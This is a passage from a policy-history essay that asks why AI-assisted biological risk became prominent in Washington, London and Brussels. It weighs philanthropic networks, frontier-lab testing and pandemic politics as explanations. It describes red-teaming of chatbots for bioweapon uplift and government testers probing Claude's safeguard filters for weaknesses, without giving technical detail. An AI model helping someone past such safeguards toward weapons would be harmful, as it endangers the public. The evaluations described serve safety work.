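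One later fellow did work on this risk. The Washington Examiner reported that the fellow was placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, and studied whether export controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks". The Examiner also counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken fellows, so the programme does not depend on one party. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that the programme was still recruiting in July 2026, for placements in 2027.

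### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks with an office in Whitehall, near the main government departments. Its main funder in 2023 was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up. Tallinn shares many of Open Philanthropy's concerns, but the British network did not depend only on Open Philanthropy's money.

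CLTR has one team each for biosecurity, AI and risk management, so a single organisation works on both AI and biological risk. Officials were also listening to it before AI became urgent. The government published a new biological security strategy in June 2023, and *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes CLTR's part in it. CLTR staff answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence and then joined a series of round tables with the officials responsible. They and their Cambridge co-authors recognised several of their recommendations in the strategy, including a lead minister, a senior official in charge of biosecurity and a council of outside experts.

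CLTR has a stake in the account it gives. Other people may have made the same recommendations, and asking for a lead minister is not unusual. The network explanation still passes a hoop test, because the round tables put the network's members in contact with biosecurity officials early enough to affect the strategy. Passing this test keeps the explanation viable but doesn't confirm it.

The round tables do not show that CLTR used the opportunity to press the case about AI. The response by Rose and colleagues spends several pages on surveillance, exercises, funding and DNA orders, and mentions AI once, in brackets, as an example of fast-changing technology. Ten months later, however, Sophie Rose, the lead author, told a parliamentary inquiry that her work had narrowed over the past year to deliberate misuse, and that most of it now concerned either screening DNA orders or the overlap of AI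 and the life sciences (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

The biosecurity team therefore turned to AI at about the same time as the government did, and may have been persuading officials or responding to them. CLTR's AI team might have raised biology earlier, and a published response would not show private conversations. Still, if the biosecurity specialists had been campaigning on AI before the summer of 2023, they would probably have complained when a strategy they had helped to shape said little about AI.

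Rose was also measured when she spoke to the Lords. She told them that studies by RAND and OpenAI had found AI of little help in planning a biological attack, and that she would not expect an undergraduate biologist to be able to engineer an enhanced pathogen. She worried that a chatbot might one day help someone whose experiment kept failing. By then she also sat on the government's Biosecurity Leadership Council, the forum of outside experts that CLTR had asked for. The network gained this formal route into policy only after the strategy.

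### Brussels

Groups with similar concerns also worked in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The Future Society, a smaller policy group, argued for stricter duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Both groups mainly proposed rules for general-purpose models as a class, and biological misuse was one of several reasons for regulating them.

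This fits the AI Act, which mentions biology only in a recital. It might suggest that a network gets roughly the policy it advocates, with a focus on biology where it employs biosecurity experts and on general AI safety where it does not. But the European case does not settle much either way without a comparison of the Brussels groups' budgets, and the number of their staff who worked on biology, with the American figures. The late European duties would fit the network explanation if the groups had little money, and would count against it if they were well funded.

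### The critics and the replies

The critics quoted in Politico complained about priorities, competition and conflicts of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that the network's attention to speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She thought it would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, accused Open Philanthropy of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He also argued that Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so time spent on remote dangers would leave less for present ones.

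Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed, because he thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

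Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Fellows and hosts choose each other. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that money was the motive, and argued that rules on the most capable models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. RAND's spokesperson said strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis.

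The claim about screening is only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but added that the programme valued ideological diversity. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, on effective altruism's website, advertises the scheme under AI safety and biosecurity. People who share the funder's worries are more likely to see such a notice and to apply.

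In its reply, RAND similarly overlooks that a funder doesn't need to direct research if it picks a director whose judgement it already trusts. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. After he moved to RAND, he could spend Open Philanthropy's gifts as he saw fit. Even if the researchers were entirely independent, the foundation could still have made RAND more likely to study catastrophic risks.

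Horizon also depended more on its first funder than Zwetsloot's hopes for a wide range of donors suggest. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures and $140,000 from three other donors for 2023, so Good Ventures gave about 99% of the listed total. Some of that money may have been meant for later years.

The reply that the government had too few people who understood the technology is the most persuasive, because Politico's critics largely accepted it. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends Horizon to donors. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organizations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also paid for congressional fellows. If Horizon had not existed, those organizations'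 fellows would have filled some of its posts, and a molecular biologist among them might well have raised the same danger. Other posts would have stayed empty, leaving the senator more dependent on lobbyists.

The critics also had good access to policymakers. Raji attended the Senate's AI forum in September 2023, as Horizon fellows did, and Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before. Researchers concerned with discrimination and privacy formed a rival epistemic community, and the mixed priorities of Biden's executive order suggest that his administration listened to both communities.

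### Opportunity and effect

A grant shows that somebody had an opportunity to influence a decision, but not that they took it or that officials would otherwise have decided differently. Open Philanthropy funded so much of this field that its grantees would have had some connection to almost any decision on AI and biology, whether or not they affected it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of finding such a connection is 0.9 if the grantees caused the decision and 0.8 if they made no difference. Finding one would then multiply the odds that they caused it by only about 1.1.

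Lazzaro (2023) retold Politico's findings within days in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and described the influence as covert. That word fits the fellowships poorly, because the funder names their holders and hosts on its website.

The dates are more informative, because in Washington much of the money clearly came before the demand. CSET opened almost four years before ChatGPT's release, and the first fellowship grant came ten months before that release. Matheny did tell a reporter at CSET's launch that there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", according to *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*. But he was speaking of emerging technology in general, and the head of a new think tank would be expected to say this.

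RAND received its gifts in April and May 2023, when AI was already in the headlines, and the White House obtained its promises from the companies in July. Two or three months is very little time to hire researchers and persuade a government. The gifts could have helped RAND's later work, or freed existing staff to talk to officials, but they are unlikely to have been the original cause.

In Britain the network also existed before the demand. CLTR dates from 2020, and existential-risk groups had been petitioning ministers for years about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. This is evidence that their concern was sincere, but pressure that had existed for years cannot alone explain a sudden change in 2023. ChatGPT, or something else at that time, must have made officials more willing to listen. The government already had a biological security strategy before CLTR existed, so CLTR did not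 introduce Whitehall to biological threats.

The best direct evidence of persuasion comes from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist who had worked in the Biden White House. In an email of 19 April 2023, he said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND confirmed the email. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, with an emphasis on biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

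Alstott reached legislators and moved at least one of them, which is stronger evidence of influence than grant records provide. But Romney used the word "underscored", so he may already have been frightened, and the hearing came two months after the companies made their promises on biological testing. Congress did not adopt the licensing plan. The $5.5 million gift doesn't easily explain Alstott's proposal either, since he was circulating it in the same month that RAND received the money. It seems more likely that he already held these views and that the foundation liked to fund institutions where people held them.

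The same selection problem affects the fellowships. Young sat on the national biotechnology commission, so he had an obvious use for a biosecurity fellow. He may have taken one on because he was already interested in the subject, which is at least as plausible as the fellow having prompted his interest. A better test would compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. If the offices with fellows then raised biological risk more often in bills and hearings, prior interest could not easily explain the difference.

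Much of the expert writing on the subject also comes from inside the network or near it. Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctorate, most of CSET's work and a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, and two of its first fellows were at Johns Hopkins. Their analysis may still be right, and CSET has been fairly cautious about what AI can do in biology. But an official who heard the same concern from several of these bodies had less independent confirmation than it seemed.

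### Why biology in particular

The philanthropy-funded network better explains why catastrophic risk as a whole gained attention than why biology became prominent within it. The network's grants for AI governance were not for biology, and the 2024 US memorandum treated biology and loss of control less equally than the worries of the network's members would suggest.

Biosecurity was the leading example of an existential risk in Alstott's testimony. That is consistent with the reply that the network pressed hardest on issues where officials would listen, since a senator can picture a pandemic. It is equally consistent with a sincere belief that biology, which Snyder-Beattie's half of the foundation existed to work on, was the most urgent case.

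Whatever the motive, that reply relies partly on the readiness explanation, because the existing biodefence institutions supplied much of what Cross means by a coherent field. Plausibly, the network supplied people who connected AI with pandemics early, and the biodefence offices gave officials a way to act on that concern. Combining the two explanations fits Washington well, where both the network and the offices were strong. In London the network was present but the offices were smaller, which may help to explain why so much of the taskforce's expertise came from outside.

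Even together, the think tanks and the offices lacked data. In early 2023, outside experts could argue that the next chatbot might help somebody make a weapon, but they needed the developer's permission to test it before release.

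## The explanation from the frontier labs

The explanation from the labs is that AI biological risk became prominent because the companies that build the models looked for it, found early signs of it and told governments. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, let outside biologists test its models from February 2023, a month before it released its chatbot, Claude. In July its chief executive described the findings to the US Senate.

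The frontier labs could have influenced governments in two ways. The first is proximity, where a government close to the labs gets private briefings, early access to models, and staff who have worked in both government and the labs. The second is self-reporting, where a lab decides which dangers to test for and publishes its results and thresholds, and officials who have no tests of their own adopt its categories.

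If proximity is the mechanism, governments that deal with the labs every week should differ from those that don't. Self-reporting should instead produce similar wording everywhere once the labs have published, because officials in Brussels or Washington can download the safety policies without dealing with the labs.

### Gryphon and the White House briefing

Anthropic had approached the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, had once been a United Nations weapons inspector. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, described the work to a Senate forum that December. His team wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that hold back would-be attackers. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers can vary. The models made mistakes and invented things, but they answered almost every question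 correctly at least some of the time.

Gryphon also asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that one a year later might come too late.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that experts spent more than 150 hours over six months on a version of the model without the monitoring that public users face. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) The company judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone. It called this effect "likely small today" but thought it might become a real danger within two to three years. It still wanted to run experiments to measure the speed-up,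 for example against a search engine. In December, after a small preliminary trial with RAND, Casagrande still considered the lack of a large enough comparison a major shortcoming of the work. Officials in 2023 could therefore draw on the judgement of experienced biologists and a trend, but not on a good measurement of uplift.

Casagrande took his concerns to the White House in spring 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he carried a black box of test tubes containing ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had told him what to put in it. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, identifies the chatbot as Claude and treats the episode as confirming that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. That conclusion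 goes much too far, because Casagrande is a biochemist who knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one, and the ingredients in the box had not been assembled into a virus.

Anthropic commissioned the testing, but it is much less clear who arranged the briefing. Casagrande's Senate statement doesn't mention the visit, and Hiebert names no host. Anthropic was briefing American officials on the findings by July, and a consultancy would be unlikely to show a client's results to the White House without the client's consent. But Gryphon had assessed the risks of controversial virus experiments for the US government in 2015 and 2016, so biodefence officials may have invited someone they already knew.

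The briefing is good evidence for the lab explanation if Anthropic sent him, but at least as good evidence for institutional readiness if officials asked him to come. In both cases, he had something new to report because a lab had given him access to its model.

### What Amodei asked for

On 25 July 2023, four days after seven AI companies made their promises to the White House, Anthropic's chief executive appeared before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation as present risks of AI, and threats to humanity as a whole as more distant ones. He asked the senators to concentrate on a risk he placed between these, two to three years away, which was large-scale destruction through the misuse of science, "particularly in the domain of biology".

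Amodei said current models could fill in some of the hard steps towards a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". The rest of his argument extrapolated from growth in the inputs to training. He multiplied the growth in the number of chips used (two to five times a year) by the growth in their speed (doubling every one to two years) and in the efficiency of algorithms (doubling about every year). Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind a model grows between about six and twenty times a year. To conclude from this that future models could help someone build a weapon, one has to assume that a model's usefulness to an attacker keeps pace with its training, and that knowledge is what attackers mostly lack.

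Amodei wanted compulsory tests before release, giving priority to national security risks, and suggested that NIST, the government's measurement agency, oversee them. He said he concentrated on the middle group of risks because distant dangers are abstract and hard to make policy about. He thought it might be best to approach those dangers indirectly, through nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". A day later, Anthropic described its biology work as a "test project" and said governments are "naturally familiar with" national security.

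A critic could read this as an admission that biology was a way to raise other worries, but it is also consistent with the ordinary prudence of starting with the nearest danger.

Anthropic chose its leading example partly because governments already had people who could deal with it, so the lab explanation depends to some extent on institutional readiness.

The order of events fits the labs' explanation. OpenAI published expert tests of GPT-4 for help with weapons, including biological ones, in March 2023. Gryphon's work began in February and the White House briefing came in the spring, all before the July commitments. Anthropic also pressed for those commitments, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* records its support for including red teaming in them. The labs' explanation therefore passes this hoop test more easily than the explanation based on RAND's grants.

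But people outside the labs had raised similar concerns. Amodei himself cited Jason Matheny of RAND, who had done so in Senate testimony on 8 March.

The labs' influence explains the executive order of October 2023 less well. The order's most specific biological requirement applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but Gryphon had tested chatbots, and Amodei's testimony didn't mention specialised biological models. Someone else probably supplied that clause, most likely biosecurity specialists inside or outside government.

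### Biology as a trigger

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both work in roughly the same way. The company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests new models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic named its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens.

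Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the third level, ASL-3, as two sets of measures. One makes a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm, and the other makes its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone who has them can use to run the model) harder to steal. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the company's first model under this standard. The accompanying *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only CBRN misuse.

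Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that Claude would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, and preferred to err on the side of caution. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous, and it could relax the protections if further tests were reassuring.

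OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, as having "High" capability in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The company had warned in June that its coming models would carry a higher risk of helping to make biological weapons. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the labs' testing systems needed "near perfection" because 99% performance was not enough, Fortune (2025) reported.

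Under these thresholds, a company adds safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is safe, which gets harder as models pass the easier tests. Crossing a threshold is therefore evidence that the company is unsure about the model's safety, but only weak evidence that a novice would succeed. Some of the tests are fairly realistic. In trials that Anthropic ran itself, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only basic internet resources and others also using Claude. But a good plan doesn't show that someone could do the laboratory work.

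By 2026 the labs distinguished between helping with known weapons and helping with new ones. In the safety document, or system card, that it published with Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between the High and Critical levels of its framework. The labs' categories therefore now cover much of the risk that Sandbrink had associated with specialised design tools.

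A company can set the thresholds, run the tests and announce the result, and it can also change the rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Claude Opus 4 came out, accused the company of doing so. Outsiders also struggle to check reports of actual misuse, because only the company can see the conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic published 154 pages on the misuse of its models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, they include real cases of scientific researchers using the models to develop such weapons. If that description is accurate, these cases matter more than any laboratory test, but someone outside the company needs to confirm them.

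The formal thresholds came too late to explain why governments first named the risk. They could explain why it stayed on the agenda, but the American record fits that explanation poorly. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, according to former officials in a Washington Post report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Trump administration cut that staff early in its second term. Anthropic and OpenAI then warned of biological risk in May and July 2025, and the White House began strengthening its safeguards only later. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits a new frontier model, Claude Mythos, with making officials reconsider their view that fears about AI were overstated. Mythos was best known for finding weaknesses in software. The labs' warnings about biology seem to have had much less effect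 on an administration that was not already inclined to listen.

### The charge of self-interest

The more seriously officials take biological misuse, the worse open models look, which benefits large AI companies that keep their models on their own servers. These companies can watch for dangerous questions, block them and close accounts. A company that has released a model's weights can do none of this. Amodei listed "uncontrolled release" among the weak points of the AI supply chain. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) noted that people repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open models.

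Compulsory testing would also favour big firms, which can afford to hire scarce specialists for weeks. Companies that warn that a model is dangerous also advertise that it is powerful. And worrying about a pandemic in three years' time distracts senators from copyright, which could cost the companies money now.

Senior Republicans have made versions of this charge. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". The labs' arrangements give some grounds for the suspicion. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team as unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to test models and to publicise the findings widely. IGP's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’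 tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) reports that Jen Weedon, a Columbia University researcher, pointed out in the Fortune article that a red team's position in a company shapes its incentives.

The usual reply is that the safeguards cost money. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Yet the company withholds protein design and other biology research functions from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Drug companies would presumably pay for those functions.

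Restricting access may cost a company less than it seems to, because the company can turn restricted access into a product. Telecomlive's *OpenAI says it has briefed White House on new AI model* describes a programme that gives "trusted developers" GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biodefence work. OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies on it, so the meetings could serve both public safety and sales.

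Meta's behaviour is a more useful test of whether the biological warning was mainly a tactic against open models. If it was, the company best known for releasing its model weights should have resisted it. Yet Meta signed the July 2023 commitments, which included a promise of biological testing. Perhaps it signed because refusing would have looked bad, but its signature is still some evidence against the cruder form of the charge.

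Defenders also point to alarm among biologists outside the companies. Casagrande was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could do, though Anthropic was his client. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to forbid the release of highly capable models until they had been tested for pandemic risks, but conceded that it was still unclear how much easier the models made it to make a weapon.

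Other specialists disagreed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, told Semafor that each stage of a weapons programme needs different experts with practical skills that a chatbot can't replace. Michael Montague, also at Johns Hopkins, stressed that it is hard to predict what a pathogen will do once it is among people. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who warned about biological weapons rarely addressed such arguments.

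Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a newer survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 12% covers other dangers besides biological and chemical weapons, so it is not an estimate for biology and does not settle the dispute.

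On balance, self-interest explains the labs' preferred remedies better than it explains their alarm. Some independent specialists shared the alarm, but the largest companies can most easily accept closed models and expensive tests. A self-interested warning can still be correct, and officials may act on it whether or not it is sincere.

### Asking Congress for a law

In June 2026 the heads of rival labs jointly asked Congress for safeguards against biological weapons, as Fortune reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). Axios lists Sam Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among those involved. Competitors seldom lobby together for restrictions, and a joint appeal is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. The labs could still be acting out of self-interest, however, because they have more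 in common with each other than with a start-up that gives its models away.

An AI company loses little by asking for duties on firms that sell DNA, and more by asking for duties on itself. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in the same month would require AI developers, including Anthropic, to publish information about their advanced models, and the government would license the people who evaluate those models. Compliance would not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law, and the states would keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. Anthropic would still find the publishing duties easier to meet than a newcomer would, since it already publishes a good deal.

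The appeal also shows the limits of the labs' influence. Amodei had asked Congress for compulsory testing in July 2023, and almost three years later his company was still proposing a federal law. The labs got biology into voluntary promises and official speeches fairly quickly, but had much less success with legislation, which other companies and sceptical politicians also influenced. They have continued to act on their own. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (September 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the threat.

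### Washington, London and Brussels

If proximity to the labs matters, attention should be greatest where they are based. Most are American, but Britain has Google DeepMind, and the prime minister received the heads of three leading labs at Downing Street in May 2023. The EU's best-known developer is Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring. It releases the weights of many of its models, so it has a commercial reason to resist arguments against openness. Ranking the three jurisdictions by proximity to the labs matches the dates of their first duties and bodies better than ranking them by the size of their biodefence establishments, because it explains why Britain moved early with fewer biodefence offices.

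Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists who attended a meeting on AI and biology in Washington on 29 November 2023. The 51 participants included staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and officials from the White House and at least five federal departments. Four people from the National Security Secretariat in the UK Cabinet Office joined remotely. Nobody on the list came from an EU institution. Participants mostly discussed chatbots and similar general models and said little about biological design tools, as one would expect given the companies present.

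The meeting took place four weeks after the Bletchley summit, so it can't have caused the first official steps. It was also an American event about American law, which is a good reason for Europeans to be absent. Jeff Alstott of RAND, Sophie Rose of CLTR and a Gryphon employee also attended, so the meeting included people who figure in several of the rival explanations. The attendance list is better evidence that a transatlantic circle existed than that the labs led it.

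Staff moved between the labs and the US and British governments. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a reply to the British government, mentions that a former UK official led its work on frontier threats. Ben Buchanan, who attended the Johns Hopkins meeting for the White House, now advises Anthropic, according to AlterNet. His later job cannot explain what he did in 2023, though critics might reasonably ask whether officials who expect such jobs go easier on the companies.

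Access to models followed the same geographic pattern. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the American and British institutes attacked early versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and found weaknesses that the company then worked to fix. Anthropic's ties to Britain may deepen, since The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reported in 2026 that the company was quadrupling its London office to 800 staff.

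Foreign access nevertheless depends on the US government. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that the White House restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026 after suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed one of them, and that the company took both offline. A government that relies on American labs for evidence about biological risk can lose that evidence through a US decision in which it has no part.

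Proximity correctly predicts Europe's slower start, but it doesn't explain why the EU's Code of Practice put CBRN first in July 2025. Self-reporting explains this choice better, because the drafters could draw on the labs' published safety policies without being close to the labs. The companies' influence in Brussels may therefore have come mainly through documents, while in Washington and London it also came through meetings and tests.

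Neither mechanism fully explains the emphasis on biology. Amodei named cyberattack, chemistry and nuclear technology in the same testimony, and officials with access to the labs could ask about any of them. Biology stood out partly because Anthropic had tested it first, and probably also because the senators and ministers who heard the warning in 2023 had just lived through a pandemic.

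## The explanation from pandemic politics

The World Health Organization ended its global emergency for Covid-19 on 5 May 2023. Within three months, AI companies had made their promises to the White House, Amodei had warned the Senate about AI's biological risks, and British ministers had given their new AI taskforce the job of leading safety research. According to the explanation from pandemic politics, politicians took AI biological risk seriously because a virus had recently shut down their countries, and each government's response depended on what it thought had gone wrong.

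### How Covid could affect AI policy

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Before 2020, a minister who heard that a new virus might kill millions had to imagine it. By June 2023, Covid had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK and close to seven million worldwide, by the UK government's count. This was good evidence of how much harm a virus can do but hardly any evidence about whether a chatbot could help somebody make one, and a politician who remembers lockdown can easily confuse the two questions.

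Covid also left governments with new funding and new agencies. Britain's Health Security Agency and the EU's HERA both date from 2021. Part of what looks like institutional readiness is therefore a product of the pandemic, and no test will completely separate the two explanations.

The pandemic also gave people who feared AI a comparison. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. In the statement, a pandemic is a disaster of similar size, not something AI might cause. This suggests that the organisers expected politicians to accept pandemics as a priority, but it doesn't suggest that the signatories were thinking about biological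 weapons. The comparison was easy to drop, and UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023), a news story from three weeks later, includes only the words about extinction.

None of this guaranteed more attention to biology. Covid left many voters tired of the subject and suspicious of experts, and Congress never funded most of the $65 billion pandemic plan that the Biden administration proposed in 2021.

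### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The vaccination campaign was Britain's most admired achievement of the pandemic. In spring 2020 ministers set up a Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. Her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and in December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to start mass vaccination. Many in government concluded that a small expert team with money and authority could do things beyond the reach of ordinary departments.

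The UK government applied this lesson to AI. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* traces the AI taskforce to a March 2023 update of British security and foreign policy. When the government launched the taskforce in April, ministers named the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. In June, the government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the new body "the same agility and delegated authority". Like the head of the Vaccine Taskforce, Hogarth was a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister.

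Pandemic politics helps explain how Britain moved so early with a modest biodefence establishment, a question the readiness explanation left open. Covid had given Britain a tested way to set up a new government body quickly.

It doesn't explain why that body studied biology. Ministers were already citing the Vaccine Taskforce in April, when the new body's purpose was still at least partly economic. They admired the Vaccine Taskforce for its speed and could have copied it for any technology that seemed urgent.

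### Britain's Biological Security Strategy

On 12 June 2023, six days before Hogarth's appointment, Britain replaced its 2018 Biological Security Strategy. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, began his foreword with "the dark days of 2020 and 2021". He promised regular exercises, a minister who would answer to Parliament for the whole programme, and a "Biothreats Radar" to track outbreaks. The next day, the public inquiry into Covid opened its first hearings, on how well the country had prepared, so ministers had an obvious reason to show they had learned from the pandemic.

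The UK government's announcement, *Dowden*, put spending on biological security at more than £1.5 billion a year. Officials expected Covid measures to cost £376 billion in total, about 250 times that annual figure. The biological security spending is a poor measure of concern about weapons, let alone AI, because it covers threats ranging from plant pests to drug-resistant infections.

This strategy expresses almost no fear of an AI-assisted pandemic, though one would expect it to if Covid had taught British officials to fear one. It presents AI mainly as good news. Officials gave a page to AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and reported that drug companies built around AI had 18 products in clinical trials, up from none in 2020. (They took the figure from the *State of AI Report*, which Hogarth co-wrote, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth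 to chair Government’s AI taskforce*.) The main warning is a single sentence saying that combining biology with robotics and AI creates "new cyberbiosecurity risk", roughly the danger that someone tampers with automated laboratories or their data.

Officials worried about deliberate attacks. They repeated a judgement from 2021 that terrorists would probably carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030, and they considered rules for companies that sell DNA. But they made no specific commitment on AI misuse. Outside specialists did not press them hard on it either. CLTR and its Cambridge co-authors mostly wanted measurable targets, clearer regulatory standards and sustained funding.

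Many departments have to agree a document like this, so officials had probably settled most of it before chatbots became a political subject. It is therefore weak evidence of what ministers thought in June 2023, but better evidence of what officials had learned from Covid alone. After three years of drawing lessons from the pandemic, they had hardly any concern about AI.

### How AI entered the strategy

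The concern came later. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023*, a progress report from July 2025, lists AI-enabled scientific tools among the developments that had changed the risks since 2023. Officials also claimed as an achievement "a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse", and said they had worked with companies on danger thresholds. Yet this was the work of AISI, which ministers had set up separately and the original strategy had not planned for.

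A year later the subject appeared in the foreword. In July 2026 the UK government promised to speed up its defences against "AI-assisted biological threats", and officials promised to consider options for a law covering the risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities". They also described dangers barely mentioned in 2023, such as the corruption of biological data used to train AI systems. Ministers announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, although that sum also covers autonomous agents. The pandemic strategy they had published in March came with around £1 billion, so disease in general still received far more than AI.

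AI biological risk became prominent in British AI policy before biosecurity officials added it to their post-Covid strategy. The pandemic had produced a minister, a coordinating unit and a yearly report, which gave the government a way to handle the concern once other people had raised it. Labour kept all three when it replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and its ministers were still calling Covid "a global wake-up call" the following year.

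### The American quarrel over laboratories

In the United States, politicians argued more about blame than about preparation. According to one theory, the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where Chinese scientists studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. US intelligence agencies disagreed about this, most with low confidence, and many virologists still think the virus came from animals sold in a market. The question became partisan, and Republicans increasingly treated the pandemic as a scandal about reckless science and the officials who had paid for it.

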